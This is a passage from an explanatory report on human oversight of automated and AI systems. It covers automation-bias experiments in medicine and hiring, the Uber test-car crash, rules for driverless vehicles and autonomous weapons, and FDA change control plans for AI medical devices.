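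Training in AI doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

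*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study published in July 2026. Ten readers examined a test set of 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers used the tool.

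By contrast, readers did better with the tool on healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly dismissing the suspicion 39% of the time, compared with 21% unaided. A vendor might therefore lower the tool's threshold so that it missed fewer cancers, and rely on readers to reject the extra marks. However, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

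An earlier experiment found an even larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI. It suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which established its credibility, and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
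|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice because the system was simulated. Experience may also protect people better against AI errors in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

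Human overseers can catch a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. When they worked with the model, they usually identified these and made fewer errors overall than without it. In one case, AMIE described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. A doctor can discover this by rereading the report. The true rate may be higher than 6.5%, since that figure can't include hallucinations that nobody noticed.

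None of these studies reproduces normal working conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and has only begun to examine what people do at work. The studies also plant errors far more often than real ones should occur. The mammography tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, and a hospital would presumably stop using a tool with that error rate.

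### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the main reasons the AI Act requires it. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

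Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference, as the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the AI still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode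 it in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The reviewers let discriminatory advice through (a low *d* in the formula) and overturned good advice (a high *f*).

Participants earned money for choosing productive workers and reliable borrowers, not for being fair, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Some may therefore have noticed the bias and accepted it. But real employers and banks have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

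### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are hard to catch because people stop looking for them. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their main experiment, and one described checking an AI's work at first, but "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". The experiment suggests that this happens quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. A system with a 2% error rate produces, on average, 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a catch rate of 39% may be optimistic for it.

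The evidence on first impressions is less consistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Ten figures may be too few for anyone to become complacent.

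The same experiment shows why a more accurate system can be harder to supervise. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs: 45 swapped digits, 45 figures from the wrong year or category and 10 breaches of the rules. At these rates, reviewers would catch about 75. If the provider then fixed the 90 easier errors, reviewers would catch about three of the remaining ten. Their catch rate would fall from 75% to 31%, even though they were as careful as before. The share of correct outputs they could overturn without introducing more errors than they corrected would also fall, from 8.3% to 0.3%.

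A system may also be better at the task than its overseer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors and notes that doctors working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. People who rarely do a task can also lose the skill they need to judge someone else's work on it.

Time pressure makes a thorough check less likely. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code. Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had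 no consistent effect, though it was only £0.75. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

The fear of blame can have a similar effect. A reviewer who follows the system can point to its advice, while one who overrides it has to defend a personal judgement. Some US agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but the experience with typing in figures suggests it will also prevent some good ones. Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to override the system. US judges often detain defendants whom a risk-scoring program recommends for release, perhaps because the public is more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a defendant who was jailed needlessly.

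A persuasive explanation can make a model's wrong answer more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had received a misleading answer from a model did not recover from it when the researchers showed them the model's reasoning. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a loan officer can check an explanation that points to a missed payment on page 3 of a bank statement, but not a paragraph on why the applicant seems unreliable.

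### Green's critique and the question of blame

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without precisely defining the word.

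Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all of these policies, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. But the review also mentions that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

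Green also argues that oversight rules make things worse, because they make flawed systems look safe and give their owners someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company.

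Many reviewers expect to be blamed for AI errors. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study on cancer care, one participant said of a wrong result that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". But opinion in the profession is divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% wanted them to share it with the manufacturer.

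These cases show that organisations blame operators, but not that oversight duties cause the blame. A police chief can blame a detective whether or not a law requires human review. Under the AI Act, a company that gives a recruiter 72 seconds per CV may itself be in breach. The objection is strongest against laws that require only that a person be involved. It also applies in part to the AI Act, because a company can appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and never measure how many errors that person catches. If competent people miss six in ten errors of a certain kind, a miss is a normal result of the arrangement, and it makes little sense to blame it on one employee's carelessness.

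### What improves oversight

Seeded test errors, like the forced errors that Spain's AI agency recommends, are the most direct way to measure *d*. Including outputs known to be correct measures *f* too, and the deployer can put both into the formula. There is less evidence that seeding makes people more vigilant. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, since the experiment had no group without feedback. The effect of the visible failures was so short-lived that an annual test would probably do little for vigilance during the rest of the year.

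There is better support for having overseers decide independently before they see the AI's answer. A loan officer could read the file and record a decision before seeing the model's score, then look more closely at any case where the two disagree. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which this kind of procedure reduced over-reliance. It doesn't guarantee a better result than the AI alone. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again did not clearly beat the AI. The procedure also removes most of the time saved by using the system, so it suits a few serious decisions better than 400 CVs a day.

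Selective referral sends people only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the loan system from the first example can pick out 1,000 doubtful decisions that contain 120 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer, with *d* = 40% and *f* = 3%, would correct 48 errors and introduce 26. The total number of errors would fall from 200 to 178, whereas reviewing every decision raised it to 414. If the lighter workload let the reviewer catch 70% of the errors, the total would fall to 142. The reviewer would still not see the other 80 errors, because the system did not mark those decisions as doubtful.

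Referral therefore depends on how well the system identifies its doubtful outputs, which can vary considerably between systems of similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

Warning overseers about each doubtful case is a milder form of the same idea, and it did well in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models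 from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it can't show which helped. If all three models shared an error, the light would be green, and doctors might then find the error harder to catch than with no light.

Green would move the main check from the individual case to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This is stricter than the assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, which does not require evidence that oversight works.

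The evidence for institutional review is indirect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 477 professionals supervising the generic AI failed to prevent discrimination against women, but replacing it with the fair AI prevented it. An institution can make such a change before anyone uses the system. It can also compare thousands of outcomes, which a recruiter choosing between two applicants can't do. But the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, so the institution would have to examine its reviewers' overrides as well as the model's advice.

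## Vehicles and weapons that act too fast for human review

An employer can delay a rejection for two days while a recruiter checks it, but nobody has time to review a car's decision to brake. At 40 miles an hour, the car covers about 18 metres every second. A missile that appears seven kilometres from a ship and flies at 700 metres a second arrives in ten seconds, so the crew can do little more than confirm that their defences are on. Someone therefore has to set, in advance, the conditions under which such a vehicle or weapon may act, and produce evidence that it will act acceptably within them.

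The AI Act sets few requirements for these vehicles and weapons. Article 2(3) excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Cars are in Section B of Annex I, so most of their requirements come from vehicle law, much as those for aircraft come from aviation law.

### Who is driving

With driver assistance, a car may steer, brake and keep its distance, but the driver has to keep watching the road and take over at once if something goes wrong. An automated driving system does all the driving while it is on. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately. A car that can cross a city by itself therefore fails this test if someone has to watch the road, ready to brake.

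Companies that test automated cars usually start with a person overseeing the car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

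The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation. At about 40 miles an hour, the car was then 100 metres away from her, and a car at that speed needs only about 23 metres of hard braking to stop on a dry road. But the software kept reclassifying her, so it could not predict her path. Investigators quoted by WNYC explained that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over.

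The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes and, according to the police, was watching a television show. The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and thought that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB called for a federal review before companies test such vehicles on public roads.

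Both findings are fair. The operator had one task and neglected it. But Uber had built a car that needed someone to react within a second or two after long uneventful stretches, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many people would do this badly. At that speed, the car travels 89 metres during a five-second glance at a phone. A camera that checks the driver's eyes can help with driver assistance, but it can't help in a car with no driver.

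### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act sets a standard of driving instead of requiring a person to supervise the vehicle. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles that ensures authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

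A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as the average American driver, road testing would require 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 (UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026)). It has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to road conditions. None of these depends on how the developer made the software. On hazards, for example, an assessor could ask whether the car slows for an object moving towards its lane before identifying it, as a careful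 driver would and Uber's car did not.

The Act also requires an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, to take general responsibility for how the vehicle behaves and to have the money and competence to do so. Regulators can fine the entity or withdraw its authorisation. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the automated feature is on, but must take over if the car prompts them in good time. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Compensation for an injured pedestrian is a separate question of liability.

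None of this has had much practical effect yet. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, wrote in June that the government had not listed any vehicles as automated under the earlier Act of 2018.

### Safety cases and the UN rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. This is nearly the same standard as the UK's.

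There are two legal texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. It is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, including the UK and EU members. These countries generally accept one another's approvals. They have six months to object to the regulation, so it should take effect early in 2027. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each country must implement it through its own rulemaking.

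Neither text works like a driving test with a pass mark. Sidley describes the approach as "safety assurance" in place of explicit performance metrics. The manufacturer has to:

- run a safety management system, which auditors check, from development to the end of the vehicle's life
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use
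- monitor the vehicles in service and report what happens.

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in one town might claim in its safety case that they handle pedestrians who cross the road outside marked crossings at least as well as a careful driver. It supports this with 200,000 simulated encounters, in different light and at different walking speeds, without a collision. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the collision rate below 0.0015% with 95% confidence, but only in the simulator. The company therefore repeats 500 of the encounters on a track with a dummy. If the simulated taxi stops four metres short of the dummy and the real one stops one metre short, the simulator overstates the stopping margin, and the 200,000 results can't support the claim until someone corrects the simulator. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers have to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility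 criteria.

The argument must also cover conditions the tests left out. If the company has no results for snow, it can collect some or keep the taxis off the road when it snows. Staying off the road in snow makes the taxis safer without changing any parameters, because it narrows the conditions in which they drive.

A safety case suits driving better than a fixed test does, since developers could tune a car to pass 50 known manoeuvres and still learn little about how it would drive elsewhere. Its weakness is that the manufacturer writes it and wants it to be accepted. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a completed safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that competent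 work would have revealed the danger. The effectiveness of the UN rules therefore depends on whether authorities can assess a long technical argument and reject it if it is flawed.

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* points out that a car may be able to drive itself while its owner still doesn't know how to use the system safely. The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, wants the system's limits and the division of responsibility and liability to stay clear. This matters most for cars that hand control back to the driver, because someone who has been reading for half an hour needs time to understand the road before taking over.

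### When a weapon is predictable enough

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger an attack when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. These weapons don't require AI, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out. Landmines fit the definition, and so do ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

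Predictability means something different for weapons, because the law requires a commander to be able to foresee a weapon's effects on the people and objects around it. Readable code doesn't guarantee that, as the landmine shows. Its mechanism is simpler than the 40% debt rule, and an engineer can say exactly what will happen when someone steps on it, but nobody can predict who that will be or whether it will happen next week or in twenty years.

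The law of war comes close to requiring that a weapon's effects be predictable. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker can't limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross stresses that these duties fall on people. A machine can perform technical tasks, but a commander has to judge whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgment. To make it, the commander must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will hit.

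Limits on time and place can make the same weapon much more predictable. Suppose a drone searches for air-defence radars in countryside that contains, on average, one civilian device per 100 square kilometres that its software would mistake for such a radar. The drone will come across an average of 0.1 of these devices if it searches ten square kilometres, and four if it searches 400. In the smaller area, a commander could also have someone look for civilian radars first, and could reasonably expect the result to hold for the next half hour.

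Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each member to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether it would be lawful only with certain restrictions. For a learned system, they rely heavily on test results. The review is the nearest military equivalent of a conformity assessment, but the country that wants the weapon carries it out and rarely publishes it.

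### The US directive

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends the drone to search ten square kilometres for half an hour could satisfy the policy without approving the strike.

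The other requirements support that earlier decision. Developers have to test the system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to break off or ask the operator for further input. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, developers have to test it again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt.

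The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which FAS, quoting the original version, describes as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. But the directive sets no acceptable rate for such failures, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the situation. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It is also the department's own policy, which the department can change without asking Congress or another country.

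On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software from detecting a target to striking it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller revision, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably and may overlook dangers as a result.

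### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain (recommendations reprinted in ICRC 2022). The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use for the rest.

Governments disagree about the first of these. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports general agreement that a weapon may be hard to use lawfully if its user can't reasonably predict its effects. The dispute is over whether unpredictability can itself be a reason to prohibit a design. One difficulty is that unpredictability comes in degrees and depends on the setting. The radar-hunting drone might be acceptable over open sea but not near an airport. The ICRC's formula allows for this to some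 extent because it covers how people use a weapon as well as its design, but someone would still have to decide how predictable a weapon must be.

By August 2026, a group of government experts had a draft that came fairly close to the ICRC's position on predictability. The draft prohibited using these weapons where users can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It also called for testing in realistic and varied environments, and for adequately predictable and reliable target selection. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first was the ban on targeting people, since the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict the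 weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon strikes.

The experts adopted a much weaker report in September (Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). In November the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries worldwide that support binding rules (Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine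 accountable’*). Løvold writes that by half past three on the last night, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone.

The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding, and the experts are to report back in 2028. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold favours a treaty and thinks its supporters will now have to pursue it elsewhere.

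### Two kinds of advance control

| | Automated cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that people set in advance | Roads, weather, speed | Targets, area, duration |
| Evidence before use | Safety case, audits, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Legal review, realistic testing |
| Who judges the evidence | An approval authority, in countries that approve vehicles before sale | The country that wants the weapon |
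| Who answers for the behaviour | In the UK, the authorised company | Commanders and their government |
| Specific international rules | Adopted in June 2026 | None for autonomous weapons in general |

In both fields, a person still makes a decision, but it covers a whole period of operation. This counts as control only if the person knows how the machine will behave throughout that period, so the quality of the evidence about its behavior matters more than when someone approves each action.

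The evidence is weaker for weapons than for vehicles. Other road users mostly want to avoid a crash, while an enemy will try to cause errors with decoys, jamming and hacking. For this reason, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than comparable systems in peacetime. Good test results are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against new enemy tactics. An army may also never find out what a drone hit behind enemy lines, whereas a taxi company can collect reports on every collision in its town.

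ICRC (2019) observed that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for supervision, reliability and limits on operation. Weaker requirements are hard to justify for machines meant to kill. The United States has long argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, and that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. That may be true of a gun that shoots down missiles over open water, where there is little else to hit. Outsiders would need to see test results to judge whether it is true of a drone that hunts vehicles in a town, and governments have good military reasons to keep those results secret.

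## Updates and monitoring after approval

An approval covers the assessed version of a system. A locked system's parameters stay the same until the developer installs a new version. An adaptive system changes its parameters during use, so it can diverge from the assessed version without anyone deciding to change it. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* gives this as an example of the unusual problems AI creates for medical regulators. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were locked.

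A locked model may get worse if a hospital buys new scanners or its patients become older. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but nobody has assessed the retrained version. Requiring a full new approval for every retraining would encourage manufacturers to leave ageing models in use, while requiring no check would make the original approval nearly meaningless.

### The American change plan

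In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA proposed an alternative for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under this alternative, the manufacturer submits the device with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new authorisation.

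The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

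The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same three parts. It covers both updates that a person reviews and updates that software makes automatically. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The labelling should warn users that an update may change the device's performance, inputs or use.

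Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. Updates that the FDA never examined individually therefore can't become the benchmark for later products.

A manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer follows the protocol, but it must document what it did. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules determine whether a new submission is needed. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. Releasing the update without one can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks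 for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

### An update that fails its own test

Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software twice a year on new photographs from the same types of camera. Before each release, the company must test the new version on photographs of 400 melanomas and 1,600 harmless moles from clinics that supplied no training data.

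The plan requires the software to find at least 93% of the melanomas in the test (its sensitivity) and to correctly clear at least 80% of the harmless moles (its specificity). With 400 cases, a sensitivity of 93% gives 95% confidence that the true figure is above 90%. The company must also reject any update whose sensitivity for a skin-tone group is more than five percentage points below that of the version in use.

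| | Pass mark | Version in use | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 93% | 376 of 400 (94%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Harmless moles cleared | 80% | 1,312 of 1,600 (82%) | 1,344 of 1,600 (84%) |
| Melanomas found on dark skin | At most 5 points lower | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

The update finds four more melanomas overall and raises 32 fewer false alarms, but it misses six more melanomas on dark skin. The company has to keep the old version under the rule it agreed to before seeing the results, even though, with only 60 cases, the extra misses might be partly chance. It can collect more photographs of dark skin, retrain the model and test it on fresh cases.

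The company can keep the old version under the plan but can't release the failed update. The plan doesn't cover offering the software to patients at home. That would most likely require a new submission, because untrained people take different photographs and have no doctor beside them to question the result.

### An update to a lung disease model

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that a company made under an authorised plan. The company's product, Fibresolve, examines chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version.

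The plan required the company to show that sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%, and that neither was more than ten percentage points below the first version's. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
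| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed, but both intervals include zero, so the test doesn't establish that the update is better. A minimum sensitivity of 30% seems very low, although doctors use the software before deciding on invasive tests, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, cite a diagnostic yield of only 36.1% for a biopsy taken through the airways.

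The age of the test data is a more serious weakness. The patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, and the company had already used the same patients to validate the first version. The comparison is fair to both versions, but it can't show how well either works with the scanners and patients of 2026.

### Why a bug fix is easier to approve

A reviewer can usually read a bug fix and see which results it affects, as with the 40% debt rule. Under the FDA's general guidance on software changes, a manufacturer usually only has to document a fix that only returns the software to its authorised specification, such as one that stops the mole software from displaying the previous patient's result.

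Retraining, by contrast, can change any answer. The two versions of Fibresolve had similar overall scores but disagreed about ten of the 300 patients. The published totals imply that the new version was correct for eight of the ten and the old version for two. No reviewer could have predicted from the parameters which two patients the new version would get wrong. A plan for retraining therefore consists mostly of tests, while a bug fix mainly needs an explanation and a check that it works.

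### How many devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found change control plans for 43 of them, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Public documents mentioned a list of modifications for 90% of these plans, but an impact assessment for only 72%.

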